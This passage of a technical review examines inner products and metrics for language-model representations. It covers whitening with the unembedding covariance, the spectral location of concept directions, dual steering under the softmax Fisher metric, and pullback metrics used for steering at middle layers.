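The right control for whitening has the same spectrum as the true covariance but random axes. Whitening limits the influence of a few dominant axes, which often helps regardless of what the axes mean, and it takes those axes from the vocabulary. Only the use of vocabulary axes is relevant to Park and colleagues' argument about independent concepts. Because the control stretches the space by exactly the same factors, any advantage of the true covariance over it must come from the axes.

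The true covariance beat plain alignment in 50.3% of cases and the random-axis version in 51.0%, about what chance would produce (p = 0.95). Acharya and colleagues conclude that whitening acts here as a general regulariser. That may overstate its effect, since by this count whitening did no better than leaving the vectors alone.

The result is good evidence against using the inverse covariance for this task. It is much weaker evidence against the theory, partly because of how the alignment works. If W is the whitening matrix and Q the fitted rotation, the whole map from one language to the other is

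$$x\;\mapsto\;W^{-1}QWx$$

The test can distinguish between inner products only to the extent that a concept's directions differ between the two languages. If the directions are the same, the best Q is the identity, W cancels, and every inner product gives the same result. The theory predicts roughly this for a concept separable from language, since "queen" minus "king" should be parallel to "reine" minus "roi". The test also doesn't measure whether separable concepts are orthogonal, or whether steering at the last layer leaves other concepts unchanged.

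Acharya and colleagues also used a slightly different matrix from Park and colleagues, taking the uncentred average of γγᵀ with a regularisation strength of 0.1. That much regularisation can make whitening far milder. If the variances range from 1 down to 0.0001, whitening stretches the narrowest axis 100 times as much as the widest without regularisation, but only about 3.3 times as much with it. A null result from mild whitening doesn't show what full whitening would do, though full whitening would also magnify noise more.

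### Where the concept directions lie

The failed alignment led Acharya and colleagues to ask where concept directions lie relative to the axes of the unembedding matrix. For each of the 27 concepts from the original study, they subtracted the mean activation for one side of the concept from the mean for the other. They then measured how much of the resulting direction's squared length, or energy, fell along each axis.

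The main measure, the Gini deviation, resembles the Gini coefficient that economists use for inequality. It is based on a curve that plots the cumulative share of a direction's energy against the cumulative share of the vocabulary's variance, with the axes ordered from widest to narrowest. If the energy is spread in proportion to the variance, the curve follows the diagonal and the deviation is 0. A positive value means that the energy is skewed toward the wide axes, and a negative value means that it is skewed toward the narrow ones.

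The mean over the 17 models was −0.282, and every model had a negative value. However, a random direction would also score below 0. In Gemma-2-2b, the widest tenth of the axes holds 39.8% of the variance, but a random direction has only about 10% of its energy there, so its curve starts well below the diagonal. Acharya and colleagues tested random directions and found that the concept directions scored 0.082 lower on average, and lower in 13 of the 17 models. Random directions would therefore produce roughly seven tenths of the −0.282 mean.

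The effect was weak in Mistral-7B, OLMoE-1B-7B and the two Llama 3.2 models. The Llama 3.2 models scored −0.140 and −0.159, and their concept directions were practically indistinguishable from random ones on a second measure, the centre of mass of the energy along the spectrum.

Differences between unembedding vectors showed the opposite pattern. Averaged over a concept's word pairs, they favoured the wide axes:

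| Model | Concepts, from activations | Concepts, from word pairs | Random word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −0.356 | 0.046 | −0.095 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.140 | 0.103 | −0.124 |
| Gemma-2-2b | −0.389 | 0.073 | −0.117 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.436 | 0.056 | −0.071 |

The negative values for random word pairs may arise partly because the matrix was not centred. The expected squared difference between two random tokens along an axis is twice the variance, which should put random pairs near the diagonal. An uncentred matrix also includes the mean vector, which inflates the apparent spread along some axes but cancels when one token's vector is subtracted from another's. Still, the gap between real and random pairs is clear in all four models, and both columns use the same matrix.

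### How robust is the contrast?

The choice of covariance made little difference to the activation result. For a wider set of concepts, centring strengthened the effect slightly, moving the mean from −0.278 to −0.288, and weighting tokens by frequency also strengthened it. Instruction tuning hardly changed the effect in the two models tested.

Two other ways of finding concept directions also gave negative values. Acharya and colleagues picked the features of public sparse autoencoders that responded most differently to the two sides of a concept. Using one feature per concept gave −0.230 in Gemma-2-2b. Linear probes with over 99% accuracy gave −0.167 in Llama-3.2-3B and −0.185 in Qwen2.5-3B. In Gemma-2-9b, most of the probes performed at chance, so the researchers left them out.

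The random baseline makes these checks less convincing. Random directions in Qwen2.5-3B score −0.175, almost the same as the probes. Random scores range from −0.161 to −0.207 across the nine Qwen models, and Gemma-2-2b's should be lower still, close to the autoencoder's result, because its spectrum is more uneven. Unlike word differences, the probes and features don't concentrate along the wide axes, but it isn't clear that they concentrate along the narrow ones.

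The average was −0.009 for the input vectors, −0.171 after the first layer, −0.295 halfway through the network and −0.277 at the end. Acharya and colleagues interpret this to mean that the network rotates meaning into directions where the vocabulary varies little.

Park and colleagues' recipe may explain at least part of the contrast more simply. Multiplying a word direction by Cov(γ)⁻¹ divides its component along each axis by the variance there. Suppose the variances are 4 and 1 and the word direction is (2, 1), with 80% of its energy on the wide axis. The steering direction is then (2/4, 1/1) = (0.5, 1), with 80% of its energy on the narrow axis. We'd therefore expect word differences to favour wide axes and context displacements to favour narrow ones if the two are different kinds of vector, related by the inverse covariance.

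This match is only qualitative, since dividing by the variances would push almost any direction towards the narrow axes. The activation vectors also aren't quite the ones in the theory. The theory's embedding direction concerns texts that make "queen" more likely to come next. In this experiment, concepts already differ at the input layer, so the words must be in the model's input, and the model rarely predicts "queen" right after "queen". A more direct test would compute Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄ for each concept and compare it with last-layer differences between texts such as "He is the" and "She is the", using random-axis matrices as controls.

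### Steering with each end of the spectrum

If the narrow axes carry concepts and the wide ones carry grammar, steering along the narrow axes should damage the text less. To test this, Acharya and colleagues took two parts of each concept vector, one along the widest tenth of the axes and one along the narrowest tenth. They added one part or the other at four depths between 50% and 87% of the way through the network, and measured the rise in perplexity on ten Wikipedia passages.

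Strong steering wrecked the text either way, so they kept only the settings in which neither part raised perplexity by more than 1,000%. That left 13 of 30. The clearest of these for each model were:

| Model | Strength | Rise in perplexity, wide axes | Rise, narrow axes | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | 20 | 4.8% | 1.8% | < 0.0001 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 383% | 223% | < 0.0001 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1 | 4.6% | 2.9% | 0.0001 |
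| Qwen2.5-3B | 5 | 2.4% | 1.5% | 0.0045 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 5.6% | 5.1% | 0.12 |

Four of the five models therefore show a significant difference in the predicted direction when each is measured at its own best strength, but at most three do at any single strength. Acharya and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose the 1,000% limit after seeing the results. That limit excludes a significant reversal in Qwen2.5-3B at strength 20, where the narrow part raised perplexity by about 197,000% and the wide part by 82%. Mistral-7B had only one usable setting, so its result is uncertain rather than negative.

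Some difference is to be expected from the output layer alone. Adding s to the context vector changes the logits by s·γ, and the variance of these changes over the vocabulary is

$$\mathrm{Var}(s\cdot\gamma)=s^\top\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)\,s$$

In Gemma-2-2b, the widest tenth of the axes holds about 25 times as much variance as the narrowest tenth. At the last layer, a push along the wide axes would therefore change the logits about five times as much as a push of the same length along the narrow ones. Steering along the narrow axes may do less damage only because it has less effect. Showing that it is better would require comparing the damage when steering along either set of axes changes the concept by the same amount. Acharya and colleagues suggest projecting steering vectors onto the narrow axes, but say they haven't tested whether this preserves control over the concept.

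The evidence about grammar is also mixed. In six of eight models, probes for parts of speech did better on the widest tenth of the axes than on the narrowest tenth, by 1.6 to 5.2 percentage points. They did better on the narrowest tenth in both Qwen 2.5 models, and also in Qwen3-4B on Chinese text, though not on English. Probes on all the axes reached 78–86%, compared with 51–64% on either end alone, so most of the grammatical information isn't confined to one end of the spectrum.

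### Other attempts in the middle layers

The vocabulary's covariance hardly changed the concept directions that Nguyen and Leng computed from LLaMA-2's activations, but their formula leaves little room for any other result. They map each difference λ̃ᵢ into whitened coordinates, scale it to length 1, add up the results and map the sum back:

$$\bar\lambda\;\propto\;\sum_i\frac{\tilde\lambda_i}{\lVert\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{1/2}\tilde\lambda_i\rVert}$$

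Mapping back undoes the whitening, so the covariance affects only how much weight each prompt pair gets. If all the differences have the same whitened length, the result is their plain average. Park and colleagues' method, by contrast, changes the direction of every vector it converts. Nguyen and Leng measured their accuracy gains against principal components, so those gains don't show that whitening helped.

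Whitening the unembedding vectors worked well for Muchane and colleagues, and they suggest that replacing ordinary distance could help elsewhere too. But they did not try whitening the activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2-2B.

They did use another part of the theory at layer 20. To make features easier to combine, they penalised nonzero dot products between the weights that detect one general feature and the weights that rebuild another, which act like a probe and a steering vector. The dot product of a probe with a displacement stays the same under any change of coordinates, so the penalty needs no choice of inner product and avoids the problem of applying the vocabulary's covariance to a middle layer. The penalty greatly reduced the number of features that were never active, but the researchers had no good way to measure whether it made the features easier to combine.

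None of these studies shows that the vocabulary's inverse covariance improves probing or steering in a middle layer. The layer's own activations are a more natural source for a covariance. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) averages each prompt's activations at the chosen layer and uses the covariance within each class of prompts to look for directions that distinguish the classes. It also includes a useful diagnostic, which plants an irrelevant topic direction in the data and measures its cosine with the steering vector. A covariance computed this way describes the layer's activation space, but it also reflects correlations between concepts in the sampled texts, which Park and colleagues used the vocabulary to avoid.

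## Should the inner product change with the context?

The inverse-covariance inner product uses one matrix for every text, so each concept has one fixed steering vector. That vector keeps certain log-odds constant, such as those of "roi" over "king", but this doesn't guarantee constant probabilities, as Park and colleagues now point out about their own earlier method. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (ICML 2026), they argue that the distance between two context vectors should reflect how much the model's predictions differ, which makes the inner product change with the text.

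Suppose a model can complete "He is my" with "father", "mother" or "friend", whose unembedding vectors are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and that their probabilities are 60%, 10% and 30%. The first coordinate of the context vector is the log-odds of "mother" over "father", so (1, 0) is a perfect probe for male⇒female. If we add enough of this probe to the context vector to make "mother" as likely as "father", the probabilities become 40%, 40% and 20%. The probability of "friend" falls by a third, even though its log-odds over "father" don't change.

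### Measuring distance by predictions

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two predictions, P and P′, is the average of log(P/P′) over words drawn from P. It is zero only if the two distributions are equal, and it generally changes if we swap them. In the example above, it is 0.226.

For a softmax, the KL divergence depends on the log-normaliser, the logarithm of the softmax denominator:

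$$A(\lambda)=\log\sum_y\exp(\lambda\cdot\gamma(y)),\qquad P(y\mid\lambda)=\exp(\lambda\cdot\gamma(y)-A(\lambda))$$

The first derivatives of A form the vector E[γ given λ], the average of the unembedding vectors weighted by the words' probabilities. Park and colleagues call it the dual coordinate. If the unembedding vectors vary in every direction, each context vector has its own dual coordinate, so either one specifies the prediction. The second derivatives form the Fisher metric, which is the covariance matrix Cov(γ given λ) of the unembedding vectors under the same probabilities.

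The table shows these quantities for the four-word model with u = (1, 0) for male⇒female and v = (1, 1) for English⇒French:

| | λ = (0, 0) | λ = (−1, −2) |
|---|---|---|
| king, queen, roi, reine | 25% each | 70%, 26%, 3%, 1% |
| Log-normaliser | 1.386 | 0.362 |
| Dual coordinate | (1, 0.5) | (0.316, 0.047) |
| Variances of the two coordinates | 0.5 and 0.25 | 0.242 and 0.045 |
| Covariance of the two coordinates | 0.25 | 0.045 |

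The dual coordinate equals the probability of a female word times u plus the probability of a French word times v. For the second context, that is 0.269u + 0.047v.

The KL divergence between the predictions of two context vectors is

$$D(P_\lambda\,\|\,P_{\lambda'})=A(\lambda')-A(\lambda)-E[\gamma\mid\lambda]\cdot(\lambda'-\lambda)\approx\tfrac12\,(\lambda'-\lambda)^\top\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma\mid\lambda)\,(\lambda'-\lambda)$$

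The approximation holds for small displacements. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) gives an exact version by integrating the same quadratic form along the path. In the earlier example, adding either (1, −1) or u to (−1, −2) made "queen" as likely as "king". The divergence is 0.742 − 0.362 − 0.269 = 0.111 for (1, −1) and 0.142 for u, which also makes French more likely.

The two sets of coordinates also give two kinds of straight line between contexts. Suppose one text gives "Paris" 80%, "Berlin" 1% and "the" 19%, and another swaps the probabilities of the two cities. Halfway between the dual coordinates, the probabilities are the plain averages, 40.5%, 40.5% and 19%. Halfway between the context vectors, they are 24%, 24% and 52%, because this midpoint favours words that are fairly likely after both texts. Park and colleagues compare the first midpoint to OR and the second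 to AND. In an image model, the second kind of midpoint between "a black dog" and "a white dog" favoured pictures of a black-and-white dog.

### Dual steering

Adding a probe β to a context vector is the type mismatch described earlier. Dual steering adds it to the dual coordinate instead:

$$E[\gamma\mid\lambda_t]=E[\gamma\mid\lambda_0]+t\beta$$

In the three-word example, the dual coordinate consists of the probabilities of "mother" and "friend". Adding a multiple of (1, 0) moves it from (0.1, 0.3) to (0.35, 0.3), so "father" and "mother" each get 35% and "friend" stays at 30%.

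Park and colleagues prove that dual steering reaches a given probe reading while changing the predictions as little as possible. It minimises D(P_λ₀‖P_λ) among all context vectors λ with β·λ = c. The gradient of this divergence with respect to λ is E[γ given λ] − E[γ given λ₀]. At a constrained minimum, the gradient must be a multiple of β, and this condition is the equation for dual steering.

To show that this also protects other concepts, they assume that the predictions factorise. The probability of each word in a counterfactual pair must be the pair's total probability times a share that depends only on the concept's value. If P(W) is the split between male and female, and P(Z) is the distribution over pair totals and neutral words such as "friend", the divergence becomes

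$$D(P_{\lambda_0}\|P_\lambda)=m_0\,D(P^W_{\lambda_0}\|P^W_\lambda)+D(P^Z_{\lambda_0}\|P^Z_\lambda)$$

where m₀ is the pairs' combined probability before steering. If the probe's reading determines the male-female split, the first term is the same for every λ with that reading. Minimising the total then minimises the second term, which measures the side effects.

Factorisation is a strict assumption because it requires every pair to have the same log-odds, whereas the 2024 definition of a concept direction only requires the pairs' log-odds to be proportional. In an earlier example, "queen" had 73% of its pair's probability and "actress" had 82% of its own, so the prediction doesn't factorise. The first part of the theorem still holds, but dual steering may no longer have the smallest side effects.

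### The 2024 steering vector as a first step

For a small step, the dual coordinate changes by Cov(γ given λ)Δλ, so dual steering requires

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma\mid\lambda)\,\Delta\lambda=\varepsilon\beta$$

Park and colleagues don't derive their earlier recipe from this equation, but a short calculation connects the two. At λ = 0, every logit is zero and every word is equally likely. Cov(γ given λ) is then Cov(γ), the covariance with equal weights. If the probe is the unembedding direction γ̄, the first step is

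$$\Delta\lambda=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\bar\gamma$$

which is the 2024 steering vector. The equal weights therefore have a meaning: they are correct for a text that tells the model nothing about the next word. For any other text, the 2024 recipe uses the metric from the wrong place.

How much this matters depends on the vocabulary. In the four-word model, if p is the probability of a female word and q that of a French word,

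$$\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma\mid\lambda)=p(1-p)\,uu^\top+q(1-q)\,vv^\top$$

Under the inverse of this matrix, u and v are orthogonal for every λ, and the dual step for sex always points along (1, −1), like the fixed vector. Only the lengths change with λ. The squared lengths of u and v are 1/(p(1−p)) and 1/(q(1−q)), which are both 4 at λ = 0 but 5.1 and 22.1 at λ = (−1, −2). The context therefore determines the lengths, which had to be chosen arbitrarily in the 2024 derivation. Between the same two values of λ, the cosine between male⇒female and the direction from "king" to "reine" falls from 0.71 to 0.43.

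Adding a neutral fifth word can break the orthogonality of u and v. If we put "friend" at (1, 0.5), the centre of the parallelogram, u and v are still orthogonal at λ = 0, but their cosine is −0.08 at λ = (−1, −2). If "friend" had a third dimension to itself, u and v would stay orthogonal at every λ. Real vocabularies have far more neutral words than dimensions, so most neutral words can't have a dimension to themselves.

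Even with enough dimensions, the fixed vector can have side effects. In the three-word example, Cov(γ)⁻¹ turns (1, 0) into (6, 3), which raises the logit of "friend" half as much as that of "mother". The table compares ways of making "mother" as likely as "father", with the second term of the divergence as the side effect:

| Method | father | mother | friend | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
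| No steering | 60% | 10% | 30% | 0 |
| Adding the probe | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.028 |
| Adding the 2024 vector | 31% | 31% | 38% | 0.014 |
| Dual steering | 35% | 35% | 30% | 0 |

The result of adding the probe also depends on the arbitrary coordinates. If we move "friend" to (½, 1) and adjust the context vector to keep the same predictions, adding the probe gives "friend" 38% instead of 20%. The other two results don't change.

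### When a few words have all the probability

The dual coordinate is a weighted average of unembedding vectors, so it can't leave the region they enclose. In the three-word example, it can move right only as far as (0.7, 0.3), where "father" has zero probability.

A starting point near the edge of this region is also a problem. Park and colleagues give the example of a text after which only "father" and "uncle" are likely. The covariance then contains almost no variation between "father" and "mother", and the equation for the step has no usable solution. They therefore add a small number α to every variance and solve

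$$(\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma\mid\lambda)+\alpha I)\,v=\beta$$

They take a short step along v, recompute the covariance and repeat. Setting α = 0.005 barely changes the step along an axis with variance 0.5. Along an axis with variance 0.00001, the step is close to β/α, which is the same as adding the probe. So after a confident prediction, the method starts out much like plain addition, then becomes dual steering as the target words gain probability. In Park and colleagues' experiments, the change in the dual coordinate aligned better with the probe after the first few steps, then less well as the path neared another edge.

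Dual steering also takes much more computation than adding a fixed vector. With about 262,000 tokens and 2,000 dimensions, computing the full covariance takes about a trillion multiplications per step. Park and colleagues keep only the 20,000 most likely tokens and solve the equation approximately in 20 rounds, without forming the covariance matrix. This takes one or two billion multiplications.

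### Tests in Gemma and MetaCLIP

Park and colleagues tested dual steering on Gemma-3-4B and on MetaCLIP-2, which matches captions with images. In MetaCLIP-2, a caption supplies the context vector and images take the place of words. The concepts for Gemma were English⇒French and three changes of verb form. The concepts for MetaCLIP-2 included blue⇒red and dog⇒cat.

For Gemma, they used web texts for which the three most likely next tokens all belonged to one side of a concept and together had at least 70% of the probability. They built two probes for each concept. One was the difference between the two sides' mean context vectors, and the other was the difference between their mean dual coordinates. They then steered with each probe in two ways, by adding it to the context vector and by dual steering.

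They compared side effects at the same probability of the target concept, using three measures:

- the combined probability of all counterfactual pairs, which should stay constant
- the KL divergence of the distribution over pair totals and neutral words
- the change in the ranking of those pairs and neutral words, with more weight on likely ones

Dual steering did better on all three for English⇒French in Gemma and for two concepts in MetaCLIP-2, and the plots for other concepts mostly agree. In one text, about what it costs taxpayers "to build and", dual steering moved probability from "maintain" to "maintains", while adding the probe gave much of that probability to "to" along the way. Steering the caption "a photo of one cat" towards dogs by adding the probe temporarily made a picture of a cat and a dog the top result.

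Plain addition sometimes did about as well on the KL measure, typically when the pairs' combined probability stayed constant. This often happened when the probe was the difference between mean context vectors, though the rankings could still change. That probe is already a displacement between contexts, so adding it to a context vector is less of a mismatch.

The experiments also show that the theorem's assumption about probes fails in practice. At the same probe reading, dually steered contexts usually had a lower probability of the target concept than real contexts, so the reading didn't fully determine that probability.

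These results are good evidence against adding a probe directly, but weaker evidence that the metric must change with the context. The comparison omits the 2024 steering vector, which also corrects the mismatch and needs only a fraction of the computation.

### Carrying the metric back through the layers

For the middle layers, *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) fits a curved surface to a model's activations and steers along it. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, derive a metric from the model's own computation instead. Let h be the activations at some layer, and let J be the Jacobian, the matrix that says how a small change in h changes the final context vector. With H for the Fisher metric at the output, a displacement δh changes the predictions by about

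$$D\approx\tfrac12\,\delta h^\top G\,\delta h,\qquad G=J^\top HJ$$

G = JᵀHJ is the pullback of the output metric H to the earlier layer, where J is the Jacobian of the later layers. A small displacement δh at the earlier layer changes the probe's reading at the output by β·Jδh, so the corresponding probe at that layer is Jᵀβ, and the best small displacement points along G⁻¹Jᵀβ. If J is invertible, this equals J⁻¹H⁻¹β, which the later layers map to H⁻¹β, the dual step.

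Using H unchanged at the earlier layer gives the wrong displacement. Suppose H is the identity matrix, β = (1, 1), and the later layers triple the second coordinate. The probe at the earlier layer is then (1, 3). The pullback turns it into (1, ⅓), which arrives at the output as (1, 1), as it should. With H unchanged, the displacement is (1, 3), which arrives as (1, 9). If we scale both displacements to the same probe reading, the one computed with H unchanged changes the predictions 64% more.

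Wang and colleagues computed the pullback exactly in GPT-2 Small and approximately in Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. They steered the models through three changes of verb form until the target forms had 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pairs' combined probability. They measured the KL divergence over the remaining tokens, after rescaling those tokens' probabilities to add up to one. The table shows the median ratio of the other method's divergence to FishBack's, so numbers above 1 favour the pullback. For the two larger models, the table covers only early and middle layers.

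| Compared with | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between mean activations | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| Difference between one pair of prompts | 6.52 | 3.50 | 2.93 |
| Same procedure with ordinary distance | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |
| Best of five existing methods in each case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |

At about three-quarters of the way through the two larger models, the advantage over ordinary distance was no longer significant.

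In these tests, Wang and colleagues fix each step's cosine with the probe at 0.3 or 0.5 to make sure that the step changes the concept. They use the metric only to choose the rest of the step's direction, so the method differs from following the pure pullback direction.

Wang and colleagues' measure of side effects also ignores probability that moves between the concept's words and neutral words, because it rescales the probabilities of the remaining tokens. Park and colleagues' first measure was designed to detect this shift. In the three-word example, Wang and colleagues' measure would be zero for every method. They justify it by saying that the concept's words have only a small share of the probability. But they chose texts after which three of those words have at least 70% of it, so their table is evidence about the unlikely part of the distribution.

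### The output metric at the wrong layer

In *FishBack*, Wang and colleagues also tested the output metric directly at earlier layers. They reran the procedure with H in place of JᵀHJ and changed nothing else. In GPT-2 Small, using H gave 1.35 to 2.72 times the divergence of the pullback, and the difference was significant at all four layers. In Qwen3-8B, the ratios were 1.41 to 3.56. Few runs in Llama-3-8B reached all four targets. Among runs that reached any one target, the ratios were 1.11 to 2.98, but few of the individual comparisons were significant.

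The unchanged metric often failed to steer at all. It reached 13–20% of the targets in Qwen3-8B and 22–37% in Llama-3-8B, where the pullback reached at least 98%.

In the early and middle layers of the two larger models, the unchanged metric gave a direction close to the probe (cosine about 0.95), with about the same side effects as ordinary distance. In GPT-2 Small, the metric did move the direction away from the probe, but ordinary distance had smaller side effects at three of the four layers.

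This is the best evidence so far against applying an output-layer metric to middle layers. It may also explain why whitening with the vocabulary's covariance didn't help Acharya and colleagues align concepts between languages, although they used a fixed covariance and a different task. The unchanged metric generally did worse relative to the pullback at later layers, which is hard to explain because those layers are closer to the output. Wang and colleagues offer no mechanism for this.

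### Do different models share the output geometry?

In September 2026, Picozzi's *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* tested the pullback more broadly, on 11 smaller models from six families. The paper first checked whether the metric predicts the effect of a small displacement. In 99 tests at three depths, the ratio of measured to predicted KL divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

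Picozzi then compared steering with the pullback metric to steering along the plain gradient, with both producing the same change in the target behaviour. Plain steering had about 12 times the side effects a quarter of the way through the network, 11 times halfway and 7 times at three-quarters. The metric predicted these ratios well for the smallest steps, but for steps ten times as large, the measured advantage fell to about 76% of the prediction. The advantage is much bigger than in *FishBack*, perhaps because these steps were smaller and followed the metric's direction without mixing in a fixed share of the probe.

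The study doesn't test whether the output metric works unchanged at earlier layers, but its theory gives a reason not to use it there. The pullback of the output metric through the later layers equals the output metric only at the last layer. Even if the output metric were the same in every direction, its pullback to an earlier layer would vary with direction unless the later layers only rotated and uniformly rescaled small displacements.

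Picozzi also asked whether separately trained models agree on which texts are close together. For each model, the study measured the distance between the next-token distributions for every pair of texts and ranked the pairs from nearest to farthest. Across ten models, the average rank correlation was 0.88, compared with 0.62 for distances between middle-layer activations. Changing a model's internal coordinates can't affect the 0.88 figure. However, we should expect some agreement because all the models learn to predict similar text, and the comparison doesn't show that the angles between concept directions are the same across models.

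As with whitening, the small number added to the variances makes the steering method depend on the coordinates. When Picozzi changed the coordinates and transformed the added matrix to match, the steering direction agreed with the original almost exactly. Adding a new identity matrix instead changed the direction by a median of 123% of its length. The αI in dual steering has the same problem.

### One metric for many texts

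As another alternative to a fixed covariance, Picozzi averaged the pullback metric over four reference prompts instead of computing a new metric at every step. Picozzi then used this average to compute one steering vector from four other prompts. In all 24 tests on new prompts, the vector changed the behaviour in the intended direction on average, though sometimes only slightly. It disturbed continuations of the reference prompts 3 to 6 times less than a vector computed with ordinary distance. Because the reference prompts also defined the metric, this result doesn't show how much the vector would disturb other texts.

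At the last layer, an average over ordinary text has a simple form. If the model's average predictions match the words' frequencies, the law of total covariance gives

$$E_\lambda\big[\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma\mid\lambda)\big]=\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{freq}}(\gamma)-\mathrm{Cov}_\lambda\big(E[\gamma\mid\lambda]\big)$$

The first term on the right weights words by frequency. Park and colleagues avoided this weighting in 2024 because concepts can be correlated in text. The second term removes the part of that correlation that comes from differences between texts. In the four-word model, sex and language are independent within each prediction, so u and v remain orthogonal under the inverse of this average even if most French texts are about men. The 27 concepts from the original study could be used to test whether the same holds in a real model.
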